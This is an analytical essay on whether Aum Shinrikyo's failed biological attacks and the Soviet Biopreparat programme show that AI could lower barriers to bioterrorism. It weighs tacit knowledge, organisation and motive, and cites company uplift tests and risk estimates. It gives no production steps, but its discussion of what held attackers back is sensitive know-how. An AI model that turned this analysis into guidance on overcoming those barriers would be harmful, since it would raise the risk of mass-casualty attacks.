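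Amodei calls attackers' reluctance "very flimsy protection". He writes that the motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and that attackers have already used chatbots in attacks that did not involve biology. The focus on loners also leaves out terrorists with a cause, who can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over millions of people and several years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with deaths possibly in the millions.

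Amodei's best reply is his point about patient terrorists. Aum is a good example, because the cult attempted biological attacks again in 1993 after its 1990 attempts had failed. The point also shifts the argument from loners to groups like Aum, which are more disciplined but far rarer, so anyone who relies on such groups cannot also count the large number of disturbed individuals. Amodei gives no estimate of how many people of either kind have the motive, which is the figure his conclusion most depends on.

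### What the AI companies cite

Amodei's essay gives his own view. His company, Anthropic, makes its public case in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) without mentioning Aum, Biopreparat or the anthrax letters. The company relies mostly on tests of its models. In one test, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude's help. Anthropic refers to past terrorism only to say that terrorist groups were quick to adopt encrypted messages, cryptocurrency and social media, and will probably do the same with AI.

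OpenAI has left the cases out too. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warns that AI models could help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats. It acknowledges that the company's assessments use "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would go about making a weapon, and it gives no historical example. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for giving AI tools to public health agencies and other defenders, treats deliberate misuse as one danger alongside natural outbreaks and accidents, and it doesn't mention the three cases either. These are short public statements, and the companies' longer technical reports may use the history differently.

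Because the companies' argument leaves out the history, historians cannot weaken it by showing that Aum failed for some other reason. But the companies' tests measure how much a model helps volunteers, not how many other people would want that help in order to kill. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about attackers' plans and intentions. The companies therefore still need outside evidence about motive, and Aum is one of the few known examples.

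### Whether expertise was the only thing missing

The claim that Aum lacked expertise has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, expertise was the only thing missing, so Aum would have succeeded with an AI system that supplied it. In the weak version, Aum also lacked other things, such as resources, good organisation or sound judgement.

Hardly anyone defends the strong version outright, but some of the more striking statements depend on it. Sandbrink's question in Vox is an example, since ChatGPT could have changed the outcome so dramatically only if nothing else stood in the way. Amodei's main text leans towards the strong version where he writes that AI "could remove that barrier", but his footnote on Endo fits the weak one, because it mentions resources as well as expertise. Sandbrink's paper takes the weak version, since it refers to one hypothesised factor, and so do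 the companies. Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence among the things its written tests leave out, and OpenAI writes that physical access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

The conclusion that AI raises the risk does not depend on the strong version of the argument. Righetti's interviewees told him that no single difficulty stops every attempt, and that removing any one of them would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most attempts. Removing a slice makes an attack more likely to succeed, but by less if the remaining slices have few holes.

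The size of the danger, however, depends heavily on which version is true. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of getting the expert work right, and AI raises this to 50 per cent. If nothing else could go wrong, its overall chance of success rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting everything else right, its overall chance rises from 1 to 5 per cent. AI multiplies the chance of success by five in both cases, but in the first the group becomes a serious threat, while in the second it still fails 19 times out of 20.

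Righetti's own estimate quantifies the weak version. He imagines a future AI system that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. Without new precautions, he estimates, the yearly chance that one person or a group of up to five starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, or from about one epidemic in 670 years to one in a century. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the model, and their typical estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

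These probabilities are modest, but Righetti thinks that an epidemic that takes hold might kill about 2.5 million people. He estimates that the average toll would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, so the weak version can still justify expensive precautions. His 1 per cent figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. His definitions also exclude Aum, because more than five of its members worked on weapons, and the anthrax letters, because they did not start an epidemic. None of the three cases is therefore an example of the kind of attack he estimates.

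Over time the weak version could come closer to the strong one, because some of the other obstacles are shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Amodei and Anthropic write that suitable materials and equipment have become easier to get. If Brent and McKelvey are right, tacit knowledge was a smaller obstacle than people thought. Bad leadership and the need for secrecy have not eased in the same way. Sandbrink argues that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and probably terrorist groups too. He suggests that AI systems able to do research with little human help could one day let a small group manage without such a team, but this would take much more than a chatbot that answers questions.

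## Why Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had so many problems that it is hard to tell which ones caused it to fail. The cult spread a strain of anthrax bacteria that could not have killed anyone. Its chief biologist was working outside his field, and its leader wanted immediate results and had followers who were afraid to bring him bad news. Members also feared a police raid. Writers who favour the barrier reading stress the cult's money and scientists, while those who favour the warning reading stress its ignorance.

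### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from a single study, *Aum Shinrikyo*, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues published in 2011 and revised in 2012. The second edition also came out in Japanese, as *オウム真理教* (2012). The Japanese police had investigated the cult at length, but they were mainly collecting evidence for the sarin trials and paid little attention to the biological programme, which had killed nobody.

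The study lists 25 interviews, all in Tokyo, between April 2008 and May 2012. Nine were with Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who helped with both the biological and the chemical work, and 11 were with Masami Tsuchiya, the cult's most capable chemist. Endo, the head of the biological programme, declined an interview. Prison rules limited each conversation to an hour and banned recordings, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Japan executed Endo, Nakagawa and Tsuchiya in July 2018, so researchers can no longer interview them.

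The story of Endo's failure therefore comes mainly from his colleagues, who had reasons to blame him or to claim that they had only followed orders. Danzig's team saw this problem but thought most of the witnesses were honest, because the interviews took place long after the men's convictions and the men often admitted things that reflected badly on themselves. When the team asked Nakagawa whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he replied that unfortunately it had not.

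Danzig and his co-authors deliberately blurred some technical details to avoid helping terrorists, so readers must take part of their reasoning on trust. They also changed their minds between the two editions about whether the cult's sarin factory had ever worked. Earlier accounts are less reliable, and Leitenberg's *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999) treats the programme as a case study in how misinformation spreads. Even the number of attacks depends on how they are counted. Nakagawa told Danzig that the 1990 sprayings could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, because the liquid did not contain the toxin.

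### The harmless strain

The best physical evidence comes from the 1993 anthrax release in Kameido, Tokyo. Years later, the epidemiologist Hiroshi Takahashi sent a stored sample from the original investigation to the geneticist Paul Keim. Keim, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Molecular Investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo Anthrax Release in Kameido, Japan*, found that the bacteria matched a strain that Japanese vets use to vaccinate animals. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, added that this agreed with what cult members had told the authorities about the strain's origin. They had also searched in 1999 for people who might have caught anthrax from the release, and found none.

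This result is enough to explain why the Kameido release hurt no one, and it does not depend on anybody's memory. It doesn't cover the toxin attacks of 1990, for which the evidence is mostly recollection, such as Nakagawa's account of tests on mice that showed no poisoning, and the story of a member who fell into a vat of the liquid, nearly drowned and stayed healthy. Bleek thinks those attacks most likely failed because the cult never had the right organism.

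The laboratory result also does not explain why people who wanted to kill thousands sprayed a vaccine from a roof. Bleek writes that the usual explanation is bungling, perhaps no more than a clerical error, and that other analysts have proposed sabotage or a trial run. According to Science News' *Cult Anthrax*, Keim doubted that it was incompetence, because trained microbiologists worked for the cult. He suggested that they might have been testing their equipment with a harmless substitute, or that they were too afraid of Asahara to admit that they could not get a deadly strain. Two important members told Danzig's team that the people on the project knew the strain was harmless and planned to make it dangerous. Bleek calls the team's theory about this plan plausible but speculative, and considers the task almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities.

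Keim's reason for ruling out incompetence is weak because, as Bleek points out, Endo was not a microbiologist. A trial run does not fit well with what the cult did next. When the first anthrax releases harmed nobody, it changed its method and tried again, which would be odd if the releases had been a harmless test that went as expected. Asahara also seems to have been disappointed. Joyu, one of his senior followers, told Danzig that Asahara had come to think American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists sabotage as a possible cause but gives no evidence, and Bleek mentions it only as other people's suggestion.

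That leaves an innocent mistake, fear, or a plan that the staff could not carry out. The last two may both be true, since people who hoped to improve the strain later would have had a reason to keep quiet in the meantime. An innocent mistake would mean that the members lacked information. If they knew that their strain was harmless, they lacked either the skill to do anything about it or the courage to tell Asahara.

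Even a better strain might not have made the attack work. Takahashi and colleagues list several other likely reasons for the failure, involving the quality of the material and how the cult released it. A later review, *Anthrax revisited*, attributes the failure to the strain alone, though it adds that the Japanese authorities uncovered only a small part of the cult's programme. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. He believes that the cult would have struggled at each later stage, and that its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to anything dangerous they managed to make.

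### Scientists in the wrong fields

Aum recruited scientists, but few had studied anything close to what the biological programme required. Danzig and colleagues profile the six leaders at the centre of the weapons work. Hideo Murai had a physics degree and had studied X-rays from stars. Joyu had trained in telecommunications, and Kiyohide Hayakawa had worked on golf courses and housing developments. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Nakagawa had qualified as a doctor in 1988 and practised for about a year before becoming a monk.

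Endo was the only biologist of the six. He had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university and then researched genes connected with AIDS at Kyoto University. Danzig and colleagues describe him as a graduate student when he joined in 1987, though some writers credit him with a doctorate. He became a monk a year later. He had worked on viruses, but both of the cult's serious biological projects depended on bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues judge that his knowledge of bacteria was more theoretical than practical. Kenichi Hirose, who ran toxin production under Endo, was a physicist.

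They also write that the cult had plenty of money and little trouble getting the relevant information or the materials its leaders wanted. This may be their most important finding for the argument about AI, because it separates information from skill. Aum could find out what other people had done, but none of its members had done it before. That supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera's claim that instructions are the easy part.

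Sandbrink's claim that Endo did not understand a basic point about the toxin complicates this, since Endo could have had the right books and still been wrong. Such a misunderstanding would be a gap in explicit knowledge, so it would support the warning reading better than a lack of practice would. The interviews do not establish whether misunderstanding or lack of practice mattered more. Danzig and colleagues name five points at which the toxin work may have failed, and think that several or all of them may have contributed. They also write that neither they nor the cult's leaders know whether Endo ever had a dangerous strain of anthrax.

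### Secrecy, rank and fear of the police

Danzig and colleagues explain why a cult with so much money had the wrong people doing the work. Aum could not advertise for specialists as a government or company can, because a stranger might go to the police. Its leaders instead gave each job to whichever trusted follower seemed the closest fit. Danzig and colleagues compare this to an economy with high demand and short supply, since Asahara badly wanted the weapons and was willing to pay for them but still had no bacteriologist.

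Secrecy also made it hard to find out why an attack had failed. There were many possible causes, and each member could choose one that suited him. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed the bacteria. An outside expert might have settled the argument, but the cult could not consult one without risking exposure.

Endo had a high rank in the cult because of his spiritual progress and his skill at raising money, and Danzig and colleagues write that his position kept the biological programme going despite repeated failures. He contributed a ceremony in which new members paid thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood. The cult claimed that tests at Kyoto University had found a special form of DNA in his blood. Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, discovered that no such tests had taken place. He was preparing to expose the cult when its members murdered him, his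 wife and their baby son in November 1989.

Insiders also had good reason to be careful, because the cult tortured people who disobeyed and had already killed a member who wanted to leave. Project leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, as Global Security Newswire reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Asahara demanded that attacks be ready immediately and set impossible goals. Under these conditions, Keim's guess that the staff were afraid to admit they had no deadly strain is plausible, though no witness has confirmed it.

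Rosenau (2001) suggested in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that cults may be the groups least suited to developing biological weapons, because a "paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere" does not encourage good scientific judgement. Aum's other projects support this view. Its members spent days searching an archive in Serbia for Nikola Tesla's notes on machines that cause earthquakes, and bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium for nuclear weapons.

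Rosenau also concludes more broadly that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people had supposed. If cults are especially bad at this work, however, a cult's failure is weaker evidence about how hard it would be for a calm, well-run group. He published the article a few months before Keim's result appeared and years before the interviews, so he had less evidence than later writers.

Fear of the police disrupted the cult's biological programme more than the police themselves did, as they were remarkably slow to act. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Members thought a raid was coming and dismantled their biological and chemical facilities, which stopped the biological work for more than a year. In 1993, after neighbours' complaints brought officers to Kameido, the cult abruptly ended its releases there and took the equipment apart.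 "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor", Danzig told the audience at the study's launch. These interruptions left members less time to build the skills that come from practice.

### Taking advice and learning from failure

The cult's leaders seldom asked outsiders for help, and preferred to make things themselves even when buying them would have been quicker. Danzig and colleagues attribute this to secrecy and to a belief that doing things in-house was faster and cheaper.

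Aum sought or received some outside help, mostly for its chemical programme. One leader testified in 1997 that the design for the sarin factory had come from a Russian source, and Joyu tried without success to recruit a Russian engineer who had experience of making sarin. In the biological programme, outside help was most likely with supplies. Danzig's team suspects that a contact at Endo's old university gave him the anthrax strain.

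The leaders also did not always use the advice they had. In April 1994 Tsuchiya, the cult's best chemist, protested that his superiors had chosen the worse of two ways of making sarin. He told the interviewers that they scolded him severely and made him use it, because of his low rank. He was not a neutral witness, because the method they chose was Nakagawa's. But the incident suggests that an expert adviser, human or AI, would have been of limited use to a group that promoted people for piety and obedience.

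Danzig and colleagues describe the cult as impressively persistent, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames a "comically short attention span", among other things, for its failure. Both descriptions fit the record. Asahara and his followers never gave up the aim of mass killing, and Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this". But they were much less patient with any particular method, and moved from one agent to another and from biology to chemistry without working out why the last attempt had failed. When tests on mice showed no poisoning, for example, Nakagawa thought the result ambiguous because a few of the mice had died, and the cult sprayed the liquid anyway.

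Aum's members did learn from some mistakes. They replaced faulty equipment with better designs, and Danzig and colleagues call the whole programme a story of evolution. In a passage that Fox News quoted in *Study*, they conclude that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same". Aum did find a path to sarin, but its biological programme had not come close to success by the time the police arrested the leaders, and Danzig and colleagues count all of its biological attacks as failures.

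### Why the chemical programme did better

The comparison with sarin is the closest this history comes to a controlled test. The same leader ran both programmes, with the same money, secrecy and fear of the police, and many of the same people worked on both. Yet the chemical attacks killed more than a dozen people, while the biological attacks killed nobody. Bad leadership and delusion held back both programmes, so neither can explain the difference on its own. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also attributes the cult's nuclear and chemical troubles to unchecked fantasy, its own ideological rules and a capricious leadership.

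Danzig's explanation is that biological and chemical work require different kinds of knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said at the launch, whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The report also pointed out that the cult could buy what it needed for the chemical work on the open market. Bleek agrees that specialised tacit knowledge matters particularly for living organisms, but describes chemical weapons as only "somewhat in contrast".

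Danzig says the recipe works only for people who are "appropriately trained". Tsuchiya was, and he got results quickly. He became a monk in September 1991 and spent the next year on spiritual exercises, yet the cult was using sarin by November 1993. That date comes from Nakagawa's list of attacks, which begins earlier than Zanders's. Endo started in 1990 and never made anything that worked.

Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes is therefore a flawed test of how hard biology is. The chemical programme had an easier task, if Danzig is right, but its chemist, Tsuchiya, was also working in the field he had trained in. Aum had no bacteriologist, and nobody knows how one of Tsuchiya's ability would have fared there. Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to produce a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. They present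 it as drawn from experience and don't show how they arrived at it. If it is even roughly right, a qualified biologist would need months, perhaps longer if there were other obstacles, and Aum's years of failure were due a good deal to Endo's having trained in the wrong branch of biology.

The chemical programme also had limited success. About a hundred members built and ran the sarin factory, which leaked because they built it in a hurry. The cult shut it down in December 1994, after a serious accident that July. According to the second edition of the study, the factory never produced sarin on an industrial scale, and the cult's supply came from the laboratory. Most of the chemical attacks on Nakagawa's list failed to kill their targets. In January 1995 the cult destroyed its purer sarin because it feared a raid, and it released a hastily made substitute on the subway two months later. Nakagawa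 believed that the group would have achieved mass production in a few more years, but he had worked on the programme himself and may have been too optimistic.

Aum's chemical programme is evidence that expertise could make the group dangerous despite bad management, but that expertise was not all it lacked. Tsuchiya, a competent chemist, made something that killed people, but the cult's plans for killing on a vast scale still came to nothing, largely because of haste, rank and fear of the police. In the biological programme, these problems helped to cause the lack of expertise, since the cult's secrecy kept specialists out and its ranking by devotion kept Endo in charge.

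### The verdicts of those who studied the case

People who have studied Aum closely rarely find its failure wholly reassuring or wholly alarming. Bleek finds "both comfort and concern" in the new information. He is comforted that Aum could not overcome the difficulties despite a great deal of money and some relevant training, and that many other groups would face the same difficulties. He is concerned that the cult's bungling seems to have contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work, so a future group might be less inept. He also notes that failure did not discourage the cult, which grew bolder each time it escaped punishment. He concludes that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come.

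The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise calls the cult's legacy mixed. Optimists can point out that Aum failed despite its advantages, and pessimists that "just a few missteps prevented potentially horrific consequences". The pessimists' claim is hard to reconcile with Bleek's analysis. If the programme had more problems than it took to make it fail, the cult would still have faced other obstacles after avoiding a few missteps.

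*Lessons From Failed 1993 Biological Attack*, ABC News's October 2001 report on Keim's findings, also gives grounds for both hope and caution. The caution is that the authorities learned about the anthrax release only two years later, from members' testimony. That is a concern whatever the reason for the cult's failure, because a group that escapes notice has more time to practise, and Aum was short of time, among other things.

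Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the study. In Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), he wrote that the cult had several chances at a far worse attack, and that only luck and its "strange internal dynamics" prevented one. He added that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart", which is fair. But he discusses the chemical and biological work together, and the evidence that Aum came close to a much worse attack almost all concerns sarin.

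Danzig's best-known warning is that the world is playing Russian roulette with such cults, which follow one bizarre or empty idea after another until "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". In the study, he and his colleagues support this by arguing that the subway attack would have killed more people if the cult had not destroyed its purer sarin. They use the comparison to urge police and intelligence agencies to watch eccentric groups that seem harmless. It works well for that purpose, since anyone who had seen only the uranium project would have dismissed Aum as cranks. It is less useful as a guide to biological weapons, because all of Aum's attempts with them failed.

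The first of Danzig and colleagues' ten conclusions is that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a terrorist group to obtain. The last is that the cult's failures should not reassure anyone, because persistent terrorists may eventually succeed. Both conclusions are on the same page, and readers can accurately quote either one on its own.

### What kind of group Aum was

Aum had educated members with plenty of information, but they had never done this kind of work and had no safe way of finding anyone who had. Two common arguments about the cult depend on descriptions of its members that are not quite right. The argument that biological weapons are beyond capable people assumes that the members were capable, and its supporters cite the virologist, the doctors and the hundreds of millions of dollars. A US Senate subcommittee estimated the cult's total resources at more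 than $1 billion. Those who argue that the cult lacked expertise cite Endo's mistakes, and their argument requires the members to have been ignorant.

Which reading the evidence favours therefore depends on the attacker. It favours the barrier reading fairly strongly for someone with no scientific training acting alone, who would start far behind Endo. Such a person would be free of Asahara's whims and have fewer accomplices to worry about, but these advantages would not make up for a lack of laboratory practice.

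The argument that Aum is a warning about AI is most plausible for a scientist working outside their own field, as Endo was, because such a person may need only part of what Aum lacked. Aum also could not get a second opinion, partly because an outsider might have reported it, and a chatbot removes some of that fear. However, the interviews suggest that Endo lacked practice more than information, and that his superiors would not have welcomed the truth about his results.

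Aum's history provides almost no evidence about how a group with qualified bacteriologists would fare, because the cult never had any. Danzig and colleagues describe terrorist groups with many trained biologists as a grave concern, and think that a group backed by a government would be much more likely to succeed, since governments have more staff and can bring in outside experts.

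## What the Soviet programme shows about knowledge and scale

Biopreparat had the government backing, specialists and time that Aum never had, and the Soviet programme produced biological weapons. Both sides of the debate cite it. Those who favour the barrier reading stress how long the work took despite these advantages, while those who favour the warning reading stress that it succeeded and that the people who did the work were short of money when the Soviet Union collapsed.

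### How Biopreparat worked

In the late 1960s Soviet military leaders were losing interest in biological weapons because they now had nuclear ones. Amy Smithson, an independent analyst who has visited 16 Soviet facilities and interviewed more than 100 of their scientists, describes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov revived that interest. He wrote an influential paper urging the state to apply the latest biotechnology to weapons. A secret decree relaunched the programme in 1971, and another created Biopreparat in 1973 as its civilian cover.

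Biopreparat had just under 40 facilities. They reported to the ministry responsible for the medical and microbiological industries, but a directorate of the Ministry of Defence funded and supervised them. The KGB guarded the buildings and spied on the staff.

Scientists learned in stages what they were working on. Most new recruits had accepted what looked like ordinary jobs studying disease, and found it odd that they were not allowed to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories. Officials told those who reached the second level of secrecy that the work was purely defensive, and at the third level they learned that it was not. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

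The Soviet programme's secrecy is central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that hidden programmes learn slowly. She made it in a 2012 article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and then in a book of the same name, which compares the Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum.

### Stepnogorsk and Vector

Her best evidence is the Soviet attempt to make an anthrax weapon, designed by scientists at a Russian institute, at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant received long protocols and samples, but its staff could not produce the weapon. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years. The whole effort lasted five years, and the resulting weapon differed from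 the original.

She writes that a smallpox weapon followed the same pattern. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes what is probably the same case, at a new Biopreparat institute called Vector. Its staff were excellent virologists from the local university, led by a well-known smallpox expert, but they had never worked on weapons. They took about five years to learn, even with training from another facility's weapons scientists, and she thinks they would have needed much longer alone. American veterans told her that they had worked for about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

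Stepnogorsk is better evidence about tacit knowledge than Aum, where so much went wrong that no one can isolate the effect of missing skill. The plant's staff had instructions, samples, a factory and state protection, but they were stuck until experienced people arrived. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, and the result is what one would expect if the visitors had knowledge that the instructions left out.

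This is still only one case, and some of what the visitors knew may have been the "weak" kind of tacit knowledge, which a better protocol might have included. But if the three years of adaptation were part of the five-year delay, as her account seems to imply, the staff spent more than half of the delay on trial and error at their own site, after the visitors had passed on what they could. This part of the story supports the barrier reading most, because no adviser, whether a colleague or an AI system, could have done that work for them.

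The same difficulty arises outside weapons work and Soviet management. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells Hear This Idea about a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique, mastered it, and could not repeat it after he went home. Her other example comes from laser physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the figures up. After the Soviet Union fell, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his method, which involved hanging the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team matched the results after about a year of practice.

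The sapphire story also supports the warning reading. The crucial trick can be stated in one sentence, so it was tacit only in the sense that nobody had passed it on, and a single traveller was enough to take it abroad. People also retell these cases because the transfer was so hard. Techniques spread through ordinary science every day without anyone writing about it, and drug companies routinely move complicated processes between sites.

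### What rests on Alibek, and what does not

The accounts of the transfers come mostly from interviews with people who worked in the programme. Kathleen Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, also studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* concludes that making a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Because of their collaboration, the agreement between the two researchers is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would provide.

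Experts' answers in interviews of this kind can depend on how the question is asked, as one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own stories shows. Soon after the anthrax letters, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course they could, because it was easy. She then asked him to describe the work from beginning to end. At each stage he mentioned something else that the terrorists would have to know, and he concluded that it was perhaps not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. She reasonably infers that experts forget how much they know. But experts who are asked a question that invites a list of difficulties will usually give one, and the length of the list does not show how many groups could deal with them.

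Alibek is still the main witness for the size of the programme. Smithson puts the total workforce at about 65,000, a little above his figure, and relies on his memoir throughout her account of the organisation. Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. She writes that the Ministry of Defence's directorate supplied most of Biopreparat's staff, but gives the directorate about 15,000 people and Biopreparat 30,000. Alibek ran the Stepnogorsk plant for part of the 1980s, so he was well placed to know about the transfer there and had a personal stake in how it looked.

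Other evidence, including Yeltsin's 1992 admission, supports the outline of the programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published a long history of it in 2012, drawing on documents and interviews with former participants, and Smithson cites both that history and Alibek for the founding decrees and the army's institutes. The existence, structure and purpose of Biopreparat are therefore well established, but the staff totals are best treated as one insider's estimates. Errors in those estimates would only slightly weaken the barrier reading, because the account of the transfers does not depend on them.

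### How much the programme achieved

How much material the Soviet Union made is also uncertain. Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016) is a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. In its introduction, the sociologist Lynn Eden puts Soviet output of anthrax bacteria in the hundreds of tons, and credits the programme with smaller amounts of smallpox and plague that still came to many tons. Her source is a 1998 New York Times report on warnings by the defector Alibek.

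He may have been repeating false figures in good faith. Smithson explains that Soviet managers across the economy falsified production records to meet their five-year targets, and the historian Alex Spelling notes in his review that scientists in the weapons programme often falsified results too. It is also easy to confuse a plant's wartime capacity with its actual output. But even a small fraction of the reported total would have been a large arsenal.

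In its careful form, the barrier reading accounts for this success. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, notes that the book does not claim that large-scale production could never happen, only that it is most likely in certain contexts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in her reply to reviewers that "Bioweapons are not unfeasible; the U.S. and the Soviet Union produced them." She argues that the Soviet results were poor for the effort. By the 1960s the programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. She says that its last two decades, the Biopreparat years, produced no weapons based on genetically engineered organisms, although the state had greatly expanded the programme.

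The political scientist Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, asked how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything at all. The book describes the programme's structure as the opposite of what scientists need to use knowledge well, and attributes the failures of the Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes to a similar structure. Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation might have helped, because its scientists could escape interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape interference from Saddam Hussein.

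Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this. She replied that the KGB and the Communist Party had people in every facility, and that South Africa's programme was completely free of political control, a freedom its director used to enrich himself. She credited the Soviet successes to scientific expertise from earlier decades and to a few facility directors and politicians who worked around the system.

Her answer is plausible, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how hard the work itself is. If some directors got results by protecting their staff from a bad system, the system caused part of the delay elsewhere. Alexander Montgomery, who also reviewed the book, similarly objected that the programme had so many problems that its failure to produce genetically engineered weapons is a poor test of whether anyone could. As with Aum, the record shows the combined effect of difficult science and bad organisation,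 and a well-run programme might have taken much less time.

### What counts as a weapon

Another of Hymans's objections, that the book never defines success, bears more directly on terrorism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, although their generals were dissatisfied, and the other three programmes failed. The Rajneesh cult's salmonella attack made hundreds of people ill, but it does not count as a success because it was not a weapon of mass casualties.

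Hymans thought the case studies implied, worryingly, that killing large numbers of people is easier than making a weapon an army would accept. Armies want predictable effects on a chosen target and safety for their own troops, and a terrorist might not care about any of these. He pointed to the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, which he believed could have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather. The accident happened years before the Soviet military had an anthrax weapon that met its standards.

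Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that the anthrax involved was still under development. That is correct on her definition, but the anthrax still killed people. Hymans's standard is more useful for judging the risk of terrorism, since an attacker would not need a weapon that met military requirements. His example supports only part of his case, however. The accident shows that material short of a finished weapon can kill. It leaves open whether a small group could make such material, because the anthrax came from a large military site with decades of Soviet research behind it.

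### The scientists who might have left

If the knowledge was in people, it could go wherever they went. In the 1990s, Western governments feared that unpaid or underpaid weapons scientists might sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. They also worried about the institutes' collections of dangerous organisms. Vogel's *Pathogen Proliferation* describes American efforts to secure the collections through the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which Lugar had helped to found. The United States also paid for research projects at the old institutes, so that the scientists would stay where it could keep track of them.

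As far as Leitenberg knew in 2018, the programme's people and materials never reached terrorists. The record on governments is less clear. Press reports in the late 1990s claimed that Iran had approached former Soviet biologists and hired a few, but there is no public proof that it gained a weapon from them. The best-known emigrants, including Alibek, went to Britain or the United States and told those governments what they knew.

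Supporters of each reading can explain this outcome. On the warning reading, the danger was real, and the money and jobs kept it in check. On the barrier reading, a scientist who emigrated alone would have left behind the colleagues, routines and equipment the work depended on, and would have been much less useful to a new employer than people feared. Few of the scientists may have been willing to help, too. The absence of known cases does not show which of these mattered most, and a successful secret transfer would not necessarily have become public.

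Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the aid was badly designed for some institutes. Where whole teams held the important knowledge, paying a team to keep working together, often on the same organisms, preserved what the donors wanted to see disappear. The team could later have moved abroad together, or Russia could have revived its programme. She told Hear This Idea that her own instinct in the early 2000s had also been to keep everyone in place, and that she changed her mind after studying how the individual institutes worked.

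Vogel writes that the necessary skills are not readily available and reside in the experience of former weapons scientists. Her criticism depends on this claim about tacit knowledge, which is reassuring about a group that has only documents but alarming about one that can hire the scientists. Stepnogorsk supports both conclusions, since the plant failed with the documents and succeeded after the visit. The risk of a group hiring the scientists has become less worrying with time. More than 30 years after the programme ended, many of them have retired or died, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that the rest would need time to recover their skills, although they would still learn faster than a beginner.

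### Whether a small group would need a large programme

The Soviet programme's 65,000 employees do not show that ten people could achieve nothing. The total reflects the Soviet state's aims and organisation, which a terrorist group would not need to copy. About 10,000 of the staff worked for the Ministry of Agriculture on weapons against crops and livestock. Several bodies ran their own institutes, and secrecy stopped a discovery at one from helping the others. The programme also had plants meant for wartime production, and central planning shaped its budgets. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan that included two new production facilities.

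A programme's success shows that its staff was large enough for that task in those conditions, but not that a smaller staff would have failed. The American programme cost far less than most estimates of what the Soviet one cost, and had achieved about as much by the 1960s.

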